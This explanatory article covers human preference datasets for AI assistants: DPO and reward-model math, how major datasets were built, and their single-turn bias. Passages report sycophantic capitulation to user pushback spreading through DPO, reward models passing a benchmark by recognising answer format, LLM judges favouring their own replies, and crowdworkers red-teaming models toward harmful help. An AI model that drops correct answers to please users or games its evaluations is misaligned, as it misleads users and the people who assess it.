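# Human preference datasets for training AI assistants: what they contain, why most are single-turn, and the case for multi-turn data

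## What a preference dataset is and how it trains an assistant

A human preference dataset records which replies people preferred when they compared replies from a language model. Developers use these records to train AI assistants to produce more replies of the preferred kind. The basic unit is the preference pair, which consists of two replies to the same prompt or conversation, one marked chosen and the other rejected. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used the method to train agents in settings such as Atari games, with a human overseer's comparisons of stretches of behaviour replacing a score from the environment. When researchers later applied the method to language models, they usually had people compare single replies instead of longer stretches of behaviour.

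### Where preference data enters training

An assistant starts as a pretrained model, a network that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. It can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the model to imitate good replies to example prompts. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on this kind of training that SFT usually measures error only on the assistant's words, so the model learns to write replies rather than prompts. Preference optimization then makes chosen replies more likely than rejected ones.

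OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the pattern for this kind of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors then ranked the model's outputs on 33,000 prompts, and a second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings. The last step trained the assistant on 31,000 prompts, using the reward model to score its answers, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters preferred the SFT model to the original GPT-3, and preferred the RLHF model to both.

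The order of the stages has stayed the same, though preference data now tends to come in the middle. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of training for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI: pretraining, SFT, preference optimization, and then reinforcement learning that relies heavily on answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, SFT used about 2.3 million examples and preference optimization at most 200,000. A strong model and a weak one produced the preference pairs, and no human rated them, so "human preference data" is now a loose name for preference datasets as a whole.

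### Why people compare replies instead of writing them

Nobody knows how to write down a formula for a good reply. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, treats people's choices as a substitute for that formula, and adds that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. Most people can say which of two short poems they like better, but few could write either. Comparisons can also reinforce things a model does only occasionally. A model trained on a lot of mediocre code can sometimes write excellent code, and if a rater keeps choosing the excellent version, training on those choices makes the model write such code more often, without the rater having to write any.

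Raters can disagree even when a comparison is easy to make. The contractors who compared responses for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other about 73% of the time, while random choices would give 50% agreement. So for roughly one comparison in four, a different rater would have reversed the label.

### One record, from screen to file

Suppose a rater asks how to fix a dripping kitchen tap and sees two replies. Reply A asks what kind of tap it is, and Reply B lists five possible causes. The rater marks A as "slightly better".

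Raters usually compare two replies, but InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine at once. Each ranking can be converted into pairs, so four replies give six pairs and nine give 36. Some rating scales have five points with a tie in the middle, while others have eight points and no tie, so the rater must favor one reply. Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes four strengths of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", and a further step in which raters could edit the reply they had chosen. The edited reply then ranked first, the chosen reply second and the rejected reply third.

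Most of this detail disappears before training. What happens to the mild preference for reply A depends on whose project it is:

- Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which introduced Anthropic's dataset, the field's standard example, discarded choices at the weakest strength and gave all the others equal weight.
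- Meta's Llama 3 team trained only on "better" and "significantly better", so this pair would go in the bin.
- *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a framework for simulating human feedback, kept "slightly better" choices, around 18% of its total, and counted them the same as the rest.

Some developers have tried to keep data on how strongly the rater preferred one reply. Llama 2's reward model was trained to score the two replies further apart when the preference was strong, but according to Lambert the Llama 3 team dropped this because the benefit shrank at scale. So a typical training record has three fields: the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply.

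### From choices to scores

To train on such a record, developers need a link between choices and numbers. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Give reply A a score *a* and reply B a score *b*. The probability that a rater prefers A is then:

P(A over B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Dividing the top and bottom of the middle expression by exp(a) gives the last one, which depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 100 to both scores would therefore leave the result the same.

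Suppose the reward model gives the question about the tap a score of 1.2 and the list of causes 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) is 0.69, so the reward model predicts that about 69 in 100 raters would choose the question. Training then tries to reduce a loss, which here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. The loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37, if the rater chose the question, and −ln 0.31, or 1.17, if the rater chose the list. Training also pushes the scores harder when the choice was less expected, in proportion to 0.31 if the rater chose the question and 0.69 if the rater chose the list.

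After training on many thousands of pairs, the reward model can score replies that no rater has seen. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting from the SFT model. The penalty matters because the reward model is accurate only for replies somewhat like those it was trained on.

All this assumes that one number per reply can account for people's choices. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert objects that preferences shift with context and framing and can even run in a circle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce such a circle. People still use the formula because it works well enough, not because they think it describes human judgment.

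### Training without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The reinforcement learning problem just described has an exact solution on paper: the ideal model takes the SFT model's probability for each reply, multiplies it by exp(score/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The constant β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model in place. Solving that equation for the score gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new probability and the old one, plus a term that is the same for every reply to a given prompt. Bradley and Terry's formula uses only differences between scores, so the shared term cancels. What is left is the objective of direct preference optimization (DPO):

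Loss = −ln σ( β ln[π(c|x) / π₀(c|x)] − β ln[π(d|x) / π₀(d|x)] )

Here x is the prompt with any earlier conversation, c the chosen reply and d the rejected one. π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO began, and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)), the same curve as before. DPO trains the model to make the chosen reply more likely than it was at the start and the rejected reply less likely, and it pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting.

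At the start of training, both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls whenever the chosen reply's ratio rises relative to the rejected reply's, even if both replies become less likely. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of the chosen reply and halving that of the rejected one lowers the loss to about 0.63. Halving the probability of the chosen reply and quartering that of the rejected one also lowers it, to about 0.66.

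### A chosen reply need not be good

Neither formula measures how good the chosen reply is, because the label records only that it was preferred to the other reply shown. Both replies to the question about the tap could be wrong, and the pair would still be usable.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how far this goes by using a deliberately silly target, the number of bold section headings in a reply. Their starting model, with 3 billion parameters, wrote 5.9 headings on average. SFT on replies with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, as expected from imitation. DPO on pairs in which a three-heading reply was preferred to a two-heading reply raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. Swapping the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with equal counts left it roughly unchanged. The model had learned the direction of the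 difference between the replies and went far beyond the number of headings in either one.

The effect on ordinary quality is much smaller but in the same direction. Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs written entirely by weaker models. DPO raised its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.5, while training it to imitate the same chosen replies lowered the average to 56.1. The chosen replies still should not be much worse than what the model already writes. The Olmo 3 team relied on the same principle. Training their reasoning model to further imitate a strong outside model, Qwen3 32B, was making it worse, so they paired Qwen3 32B's outputs with those of the far weaker Qwen3 0.6B and trained on the contrast.

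The contrast between chosen and rejected responses reflects all the differences between their two sources, including ones nobody meant to teach. For example, Qwen3 32B drops correct answers under user pushback far more often than Qwen3 0.6B does. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on pairs from these two models and measured how often it did the same. The rate was 12% after SFT, 35% after DPO, and 0.6% after DPO with the chosen and rejected labels swapped.

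### Whose replies the rater sees

Many developers want the candidate replies to come from the model they are training, because each model tends to write in its own way, and a choice between two replies it would never write gives little information about the ones it does write. Replies from the model itself are called on-policy data. In reinforcement learning, the term strictly means samples from the latest version of the model. Lambert notes that people use it more loosely for preference data, to mean replies from the same family of models.

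Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that methods that sample fresh replies from the model, or that make rejected replies less likely, as DPO does, generally beat imitating a fixed set of replies. Fresh samples helped most when the starting model rarely produced the best replies, while imitation worked fine when it produced them often. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) reported that on-policy DPO beat the off-policy version and kept improving from round to round, whereas existing methods could get worse.

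On-policy collection has its own drawback, which is that raters have to judge new replies as the model improves. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta gathered over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, drawing replies from better versions of the model as they became available. The share of "negligibly better or unsure" choices rose steeply because raters increasingly faced two good replies. Olmo 3's reasoning model learned from another developer's outputs, which suggests that on-policy data is helpful but not required.

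### One conversation, three record formats

So far the prompt has been a single message. A longer conversation about the tap might have four turns, each made up of a user message and the assistant's reply. The user asks how to stop the drip, and the assistant asks what kind of tap it is. The user says it has a single lever, and the assistant explains how to replace the cartridge, the valve inside. The user can't find where to shut off the water, and the assistant suggests looking under the sink. Finally, the user says the tap still drips with the new cartridge in, and the assistant suggests checking for grit under the seal.

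A dataset could store a preference about this conversation in any of these formats:

| Format | What both sides share | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-turn pair | The opening message | The question about the kind of tap | The list of five causes |
| Final-turn pair | The first three turns and the user's fourth message | The advice to check for grit | Advice to buy a new tap |
| Whole-conversation pair | The opening message | The full four-turn conversation | Another full conversation, in which the assistant began with the list of causes |

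When a preference pair consists of two whole conversations, the user's messages differ as well as the assistant's, because a user who gets a list of causes writes a different second message from one who gets a question. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference for such a pair as a single judgment made after two complete conversations from the same starting point.

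Many multi-turn datasets come from a cheaper procedure. The rater sees two candidate replies at every turn, picks one, and carries on from the one picked. Developers then "unroll" the conversation, so that each choice becomes a training pair of its own. The four turns about the tap yield four pairs, with these shared contexts:

1. the opening message alone;
2. the first turn and the user's second message;
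3. the first two turns and the user's third message;
4. the first three turns and the user's fourth message.

The pair with only the opening message is single-turn, and the other three are final-turn pairs. Four is a realistic number because conversations in the dataset of Bai and colleagues typically contain about four comparisons. In the DPO formula, x gets longer with each pair, while c and d remain single replies. Developers exclude the earlier turns from the loss, so a final-turn pair gives no information about whether those turns were good.

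Unrolling needs care because the four pairs repeat much of the same text. InstructGPT's developers met a similar problem with their rankings. When they shuffled all the pairs from each ranking into one dataset, the reward model overfitted (it memorised the examples instead of learning a general pattern) within a single pass over the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs for a prompt together. Unrolled choices still can't be turned into a whole-conversation pair, because the conversation never continues from a rejected reply. To get such a pair, a person, or a program playing the user, has to go back to the opening message and hold a second conversation.

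## How the large open datasets were built

Anthropic's HH-RLHF ("HH" stands for "helpful and harmless") was one of the first open datasets of preferences about general conversation with an AI assistant. Anthropic described it in April 2022, and researchers were still training on it in 2026. Most later datasets are attempts to do part of it differently.

### What Anthropic's crowdworkers did

A crowdworker typed a message on any subject suited to text and received two replies, sometimes from the same model and sometimes from different ones. The worker marked a preference on a scale from A to B, and the conversation continued from the preferred reply. Each label is therefore the opinion of one person, who also wrote the prompt. Lambert mentions a worry, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, that people may favour the reply that agrees with what they have just written.

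The task had two versions. In the helpfulness version, workers asked the model for advice or gave it work to do, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the red-teaming version, they tried to make the model misbehave, for instance by getting it to help plan a bank robbery, and picked the *more harmful* reply. To train a harmless assistant on the red-teaming choices, developers have to swap the labels so that the reply the worker picked becomes the rejected one.

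Swapping the labels does not change the earlier turns, however. Each red-teaming conversation continued from the worse reply, so by the third or fourth message the assistant may have been behaving badly for some time. The helpfulness conversations tend to improve as they go. Bai and colleagues chose the red-teaming design so that workers could trick the models as thoroughly as possible, which suited their other research. They came to believe that this choice had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to let conversations continue from the better reply.

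Anthropic mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but it gave them some worked examples with firm opinions. In one, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Anthropic recommended brief, correct advice, with a suggestion to see a professional if things went badly. It marked down a friendly reply that asked for a description of the pets, because the assistant could start helping without one. It also objected to a reply in which the assistant claimed to have a son who was good with animals. In another example, a user asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic considered any exact figure a terrible answer, because the model would have to make it up.

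Workers also learned from these instructions that the model had no internet access and often made up web addresses, but they still often preferred replies with dead links.

### Who the workers were

Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. Anthropic took only workers in the United States with the site's "master" qualification, after spot checks found that a wider pool produced worse conversations. When it noticed that about 20 people had produced roughly 80% of the data, its researchers read those people's conversations and kept the workers who wrote well, on the theory that someone who has interesting conversations with a model is also a good judge of its replies. They did not select workers for agreeing with anyone else.

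Further hires from Upwork, a site where freelancers can charge by the hour, brought this group to about 30 "select" workers, who talked to the researchers daily over Slack. Roughly half came from each site, but the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied at least 80% of the group's comparisons because they were paid per task, which rewards speed. A larger pool of Mechanical Turk workers contributed less regularly and mainly did red-teaming. In an anonymous survey, 19 of 28 select workers and 94 of 115 in the larger pool described themselves as white, and none of the select workers was over 54. Much of what a model learns from HH-RLHF therefore reflects the preferences of a few dozen people.

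Anthropic's researchers also labelled about 320 of the comparisons and agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues call poor. They had tried the usual remedy of having workers check each other, but it unfairly penalised workers who raised difficult subjects. Those workers got lower agreement scores because the replies were harder to tell apart.

### Three batches from three kinds of model

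The data arrived in three batches, each with replies from a different kind of model. Nearly all the models had 52 billion parameters.

- **Base:** 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. The replies came from a model trained to act as if it had just read sample dialogues with a good assistant.
- **Rejection-sampled:** 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 red-teaming comparisons. The same model wrote several candidates for each reply, usually 16, and a reward model trained on the base batch selected the ones with high scores for workers to see.
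- **Online:** 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and no red-teaming. The replies came from RLHF models that Anthropic retrained about once a week for five weeks. Upwork workers could also edit a reply, and Anthropic then stored the edit as chosen and the original as rejected.

Those figures add up to 162,000. The released files hold about 169,000 comparisons, with 161,000 for training and 8,550 for testing, according to *Pref-CTRL* (2026). *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes the released helpfulness data as covering all three batches, but the harmlessness data as coming only from the base models. The harmlessness comparisons are therefore between replies by a weak model of early 2022.

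### OpenAssistant: volunteers on both sides of the conversation

A year later, a volunteer project tried to build a dataset without a company or paid workers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes how more than 13,500 people contributed through a website that split the work into small tasks. Volunteers could write an opening prompt, reply as the assistant, write the user's next message, rate a message for quality, or rank several replies to the same message. Different people could work on the same conversation, so someone who wrote the second message might never see the third.

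The OpenAssistant conversations form trees. An opening prompt has several replies, some of those replies have several follow-up messages, and so on. Any path from the top of a tree to one of its messages is a valid conversation, whereas HH-RLHF keeps only a single path. An OpenAssistant tree can contain two long conversations with the same opening message, which is required for comparing whole conversations. But volunteers ranked only replies to the same message, so nobody recorded which of the two conversations was better.

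Several volunteers ranked each set of replies, and their rankings often conflicted. The project merged them with a variant of a voting method devised by the economist Nicolaus Tideman. In its standard form, the method counts how many people preferred each reply in every pair. It then builds a single ranking by accepting these results one at a time, starting with the largest majority, and skipping any that would create a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). The merged ranking leaves out the minority view, much as Anthropic's training left out mild preferences.

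Under the guidelines, assistant replies were supposed to be polite, helpful, concise, friendly and aware of safety. Volunteers earned points for their work, and extra points if others ranked their replies highly. Moderators had a "Trollboard" listing the users with the most complaints against them.

OpenAssistant contains 161,443 messages in 35 languages, but most of its conversation trees are incomplete. Of the 66,497 trees, 52,159 consist of one opening prompt that nobody had yet answered, and only 10,968 are complete. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) counted 17,966 preference pairs in the dataset. English and Spanish are the most common languages, Spanish because well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning had publicised the project. A small number of very active users wrote a large share of the messages, and the 270 contributors who answered a survey were overwhelmingly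 male.

People also wrote nearly all the replies, with only 8,576 messages labelled as machine-written. Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that some volunteers may have secretly used automated tools. Human-written replies are odd for preference training because they are far from on-policy.

### Chatbot Arena: votes from people who came to use a chatbot

OpenAssistant relied on people who were willing to do routine tasks. Chatbot Arena, a website running since 2023, collects preferences from people who have come to use a chatbot. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes before finding out which models they were. The site exists to rank models, and the preference data are a by-product.

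The first release, from 2023, has 33,000 conversations collected between April and June that year, with votes from over 13,000 users. The replies came from twenty models, including GPT-4 and an early Claude, so they were often much better than those in HH-RLHF. Arena, as the organisation behind the site is now called, left in many offensive exchanges so that researchers could study them, and warned people not to train on the data without filtering it.

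A second release in July 2025 has 140,000 votes from April to July of that year. They cover over 100 languages, though slightly more than half of the recent data is in English. Voters could choose either model, call it a tie, or say that both replies were bad. Ties and "both bad" votes are useful for ranking models but do not give a preference pair, since neither reply is chosen.

By this time the site had also changed what happens after a vote. The visitor can continue the conversation, but with two newly drawn models. Both receive the winning reply as part of the conversation so far. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, each new model receives the reply from its own side of the screen. Models therefore often continue a conversation that another model began, and Arena found that this affected the votes. Google's Gemini models lost more often in later rounds than in the first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's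 win rate fell much less from the first round to the second when the previous winning reply had also come from a Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often in later rounds. Votes late in a conversation seem to depend partly on how well a model continues from another model's replies.

### HelpSteer: more raters per reply, and rules for them

Unlike in Arena, raters for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets judge conversations that other people started, using long written criteria. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) hired about 1,000 people in the United States through Scale AI, a company that supplies human raters. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their conversations with ChatGPT. The team removed prompts that were not in English, and also removed those containing code because the raters had no coding expertise.

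Raters scored each reply from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated every reply, and two more rated it if the first three differed by more than two points on helpfulness. NVIDIA's models wrote about 86% of the replies. Most of the others came from Mixtral, an open model from Mistral, and people at Scale AI wrote nearly 6% of the total.

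NVIDIA tracked agreement between raters with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly:

κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

NVIDIA used a version of kappa that squares each difference, so two scores four points apart count as 16 times the disagreement of two scores one point apart. For helpfulness, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA clarified the rules and removed unreliable raters, and to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. Better rating must explain some of this increase, but removing raters who disagree also raises agreement, whether or not they were wrong. In total, NVIDIA discarded about half of all the annotations, leaving 10,681 prompts with two rated replies each.

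The successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is four times as large, with 40,476 comparisons. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions compared replies from 17 models. The comparisons fall into four groups: general questions, science and mathematics, code, and 13 languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for the science questions, work experience in software engineering for the code, and fluency for the other languages. Scale AI supplied the raters for the first three groups, and a firm called Translated supplied those for the fourth.

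Three to five people judged each pair on a six-step scale from "response 1 is much better" (−3) to "response 2 is much better" (+3), with no zero. They could also mark both replies as invalid. NVIDIA kept the three scores closest to one another, dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two, and otherwise averaged them and rounded the result. For example, if five raters give −2, −2, −1, +1 and +3, the first three scores are kept. Their average is −1.67, which is recorded as −2, meaning that response 1 is better. The final score doesn't show that two of the five people preferred response 2, one of them strongly. Agreement between raters in the finished dataset is very high (a kappa of 0.89), again partly because of the filter.

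The written rules also shape what is in the data:

- Raters had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, for unsafe content, or for facts about the assistant itself. A model can't learn from these comparisons how to talk to someone who is thinking of suicide, because the guidelines name that as a case to skip.
- For code, raters checked whether a reply had enough comments and followed an established style. In the language group, they penalised replies in the wrong language.
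- Raters could use a search engine to check facts but could not use a chatbot.
- In a longer conversation, they judged only the assistant's last reply.

Because of that last rule, the multi-turn part of HelpSteer consists of final-turn pairs. The earlier turns are also slightly artificial. To avoid using ChatGPT's text, NVIDIA kept the user's messages but replaced the assistant's original replies with ones written by other models. A user's second message may therefore respond to something that was only in the deleted reply. Wang and colleagues read roughly a hundred of these conversations and decided that the problem was rare enough to accept.

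The choice of supplier may also have affected the scores. Scale AI's raters mostly rated one reply "better" than the other, while scores from Translated's raters clustered around zero. NVIDIA's team suspects that Scale AI trains its raters to give stronger ratings, though the prompts in the language group may also have been easier, which would make the replies more alike.

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on different datasets and tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two replies the higher score. The model trained on HelpSteer2 scored 88.8%, compared with 79.1% for OpenAssistant and 73.9% for HH-RLHF, even though HH-RLHF is about 16 times as large as HelpSteer2. The gap is big enough to take seriously, but HelpSteer2 had both better ratings and better replies, and the experiment doesn't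 show how much each contributed. RewardBench was also flawed, because right and wrong answers to its maths questions came in different formats and a reward model could score well by recognising the format. This was part of the reason NVIDIA itself had dropped the benchmark by 2025.

Other human-rated datasets include MultiPref, PRISM and Community Alignment. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons with four judgments each, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. PRISM and Community Alignment were designed to include a wider range of raters.

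### How AI judges took over

Paying three or more raters per reply is expensive, so many researchers looked for cheaper sources of preferences. Some used votes that people had already cast. Stanford's SHP, for example, has 385,800 pairs of Reddit comments and counts the higher-rated comment in each pair as the preferred one. The bigger change was to have a language model judge the replies.

The best-known example is UltraFeedback, from October 2023. Cui and colleagues argued that human feedback would always be limited by time, money and knowledge, and that open datasets were small or narrow as a result. They collected 63,967 instructions from six public datasets. For each instruction, they generated replies from four models drawn at random from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker open models. They then used GPT-4 to score the replies from 1 to 5 on instruction-following,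 truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave it all four replies together to keep its scoring consistent, and required it to explain its scores. This produced 340,025 pairs, about twice as many as HH-RLHF.

The team also checked how well GPT-4's scores substitute for human choices. A reward model trained on those scores alone agreed with human preferences 66.8% of the time, averaged over four human-rated datasets. Adding human data to the training raised this to 71.0%, but three of the four test datasets had also supplied some of the added data. On the fourth, which neither model had trained on, agreement was 65.1% without the human data and 65.2% with it. This gave research groups with no budget for raters a good reason to use GPT-4.

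Using AI models as judges has drawbacks. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to build competing products, so companies have been wary of UltraFeedback. Arena also reported in September 2026 that language models acting as judges prefer their own replies 70% more often than people do.

The next step was to recombine existing datasets. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes a selection of about 80,000 pairs from public datasets. Only 7,221 come from HelpSteer2, and AI produced much of the rest. The selection became a standard part of the training data for reward models. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench started from the same base model or had trained on very similar data.

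Liu and colleagues pooled 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. They had people check a small core of pairs, then gave those to language models as examples for labelling others. They then used reward models to choose which of the remaining pairs to keep unchanged and which to send back to the language models. The human checkers could consult search engines and leading chatbots as long as they made the final decision. Liu and colleagues still call this human annotation, though NVIDIA's rules would have prohibited it.

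### A large human-rated release in 2026

*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes the only new collection on this scale in 2026, which comes from a French government website modelled on Chatbot Arena. The site opened in October 2024, and by February 2026 it had collected over 600,000 prompts and more than 250,000 preference votes, more judgments than HH-RLHF contains. About 89% of the prompts are in French, compared with 1.5% in one of Arena's older datasets.

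Visitors need no account and are not paid. They compare two unnamed models from a list of 104, and can talk to both for several turns before voting on the conversation as a whole. They can also react to single messages, and the site publishes these reactions separately. Such a vote is close to a whole-conversation pair, which is unusual among the large collections. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and nearly a third of the prompts concern science or education, so the visitors are a distinctive group. The operators chose not to ask visitors about themselves, so they know almost nothing else about them.

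The dataset's votes and conversations are openly licensed, but replies from commercial models, and from some open ones, are available only for analysis and evaluation. A preference pair is of little use for training without its replies. Even so, 8 of the 25 people who answered a survey about how they had used the data said they had trained models on it.

| Collection | Who judged | What they went by | Who wrote the replies | Size |
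|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Crowdworkers, one per comparison | Their own idea of helpful or harmful, with some examples | Anthropic's models | About 169,000 pairs |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteers, several per ranking | Written guidelines | Almost entirely other volunteers | About 18,000 pairs |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Visitors, on their own prompts | Their own taste | 20 models | 33,000 votes |
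| Arena (2025) | Visitors, on their own prompts | Their own taste | Many current models | 140,000 votes |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000 paid raters, three or more per reply | Five written criteria | Mostly NVIDIA's models | 10,681 pairs |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 paid raters, three to five per pair | Written criteria, with extra rules for code and languages | 17 models | 40,476 pairs |
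| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | Four written criteria | 17 models | 340,025 pairs |
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | AI models and people | Varies by source | Varies by source | About 80,000 pairs |
| compar:IA (2026) | Visitors, on their own prompts | Their own taste | 104 models | Over 250,000 votes |

### What companies keep to themselves

These open datasets are small next to what companies hold. In June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes, and its 2023 and 2025 releases together contain about 0.2% of that number. Arena says its policy is to share some of its voting data and withhold full conversation logs, although its 2025 release contained whole conversations. It now sells evaluations to AI developers, and it has used millions of votes to build products and train image models. The public dataset it released in April 2026 was a history of its leaderboards.

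Model developers disclose less about their preference data. Meta never released the more than one million comparisons behind Llama 2. Arena repeated an outside estimate that those comparisons cost about $8 million, which would be less than $8 each. When Llama 3 came out, Meta gave only a combined figure of 10 million examples for SFT and preference training. Its later technical report explained the rating scale, but Meta kept the comparisons private.

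Lambert, who has bought this kind of data, describes a market that discourages openness. The default contract terms often forbid buyers to publish the results. A small contract costs around $500,000 and runs for about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers often have to discard much of the early batches while they and the supplier work out what the instructions mean. Suppliers favour large or famous customers, and want buyers to book mathematics and coding work weeks ahead. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on preference data that never went into a finished model.

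For the leading commercial assistants, outsiders don't know how many comparisons there were, who made them, or what the balance was between human and AI judgments. In most cases they also don't know what instructions the raters had, though OpenAI published its instructions for InstructGPT. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all still hiring specialists to rate and write data. Many chatbots also ask users to compare two replies or click a thumbs-up, but whether this feedback is used for training or only for evaluation varies by product.

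According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. That includes Olmo 3, whose published preference pairs had no human raters.

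## How much of the data is single-turn, and the case for keeping it so

Critics who call preference data "single-turn" may mean that the prompts contain no earlier conversation, so a model only practises answering opening messages. They may also mean that when a record does include earlier conversation, the two sides differ only in the last reply. *MUSIC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a way to generate contrasting conversations automatically, makes both complaints in one sentence about a group of datasets that includes HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Pairs that differ only in the last reply can supply the missing context, but only pairs of whole conversations show a model how one conversation can go better than another.

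### Counting the turns

Most pairs in HH-RLHF include earlier conversation. Each conversation has about four comparisons, so only about one pair in four has just an opening message as context. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of 2.3 turns per record for the dataset, while *Llama 2* reports 3.0. But in every pair with earlier conversation, the two responses being compared differ only in the final turn.

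*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) used only the last round of each HH-RLHF dialogue, which turned the dataset into single-turn pairs. Without the earlier rounds, there is no way to tell what "it" refers to in a last message such as "can you make it shorter?"

Chatbot Arena, by contrast, is mostly single-turn. Its 243,000 conversations up to January 2024 averaged 1.3 turns, so at most about 30% had more than one. Visitors who couldn't decide after the first replies could keep talking to both models before voting. Each model then continued from its own earlier replies, and the vote covered both conversations in full. These multi-turn records are therefore pairs of whole conversations, the kind of data critics say is missing. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), a comparison of preference-training methods, removed all of them before training because the two conversations diverge after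 the first turn.

In the 2025 release, Arena found that about 70% of votes were the first in their session, though one session had 118 votes. The number of votes only roughly indicates the number of turns. Arena passes the winning reply to both of the next models, so most later votes give pairs of conversations that differ only in the final reply, except after a tie or a "both bad" vote.

PRISM and Community Alignment also collected choices over several turns. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, reports that the median rater made 67 comparisons in 26 conversations for that dataset and 19 in 6 for PRISM. This suggests that roughly 60% of comparisons in Community Alignment and 70% in PRISM follow earlier turns in the same conversation. In PRISM, 21 models supplied the opening replies, but all later candidates came from the model the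 rater had preferred at the start, so later choices are between two samples from one model, which are probably more alike than the opening replies.

| Dataset | How much earlier conversation | Where the two sides diverge |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | About 75% of pairs have some (estimate) | Last reply |
| OpenAssistant | Varies with the position in the tree | Last reply |
| Chatbot Arena, to January 2024 | At most about 30% have some | First reply onwards |
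| Arena, 2025 | About 30% of votes come later in a session | Usually the last reply |
| UltraFeedback | None | The only reply |
| HelpSteer2 | 29% have some | Last reply |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 3.5 turns on average | Last reply |
| PRISM | About 70% have some (estimate) | Last reply |
| Community Alignment | About 60% have some (estimate) | Last reply |
| Llama 2, in-house | 3.9 turns on average | Last reply |
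| Llama 3, in-house | 3.8 turns on average | Last reply |

Meta's private data comes from multi-turn conversations. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, raters held live conversations and compared replies at each turn. General English conversations made up 82% of the comparisons and averaged 4.1 turns, while those about reasoning and tools averaged 1.6. Meta then unrolled the conversations, so this data too consists of single-turn and final-turn pairs.

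Supervised fine-tuning data can be mostly single-turn or mostly multi-turn. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that 95.5% of examples in Tulu and 30% in SmolTalk, two open collections, are single-turn. This kind of data doesn't require comparing responses, so a long conversation needs only one version.

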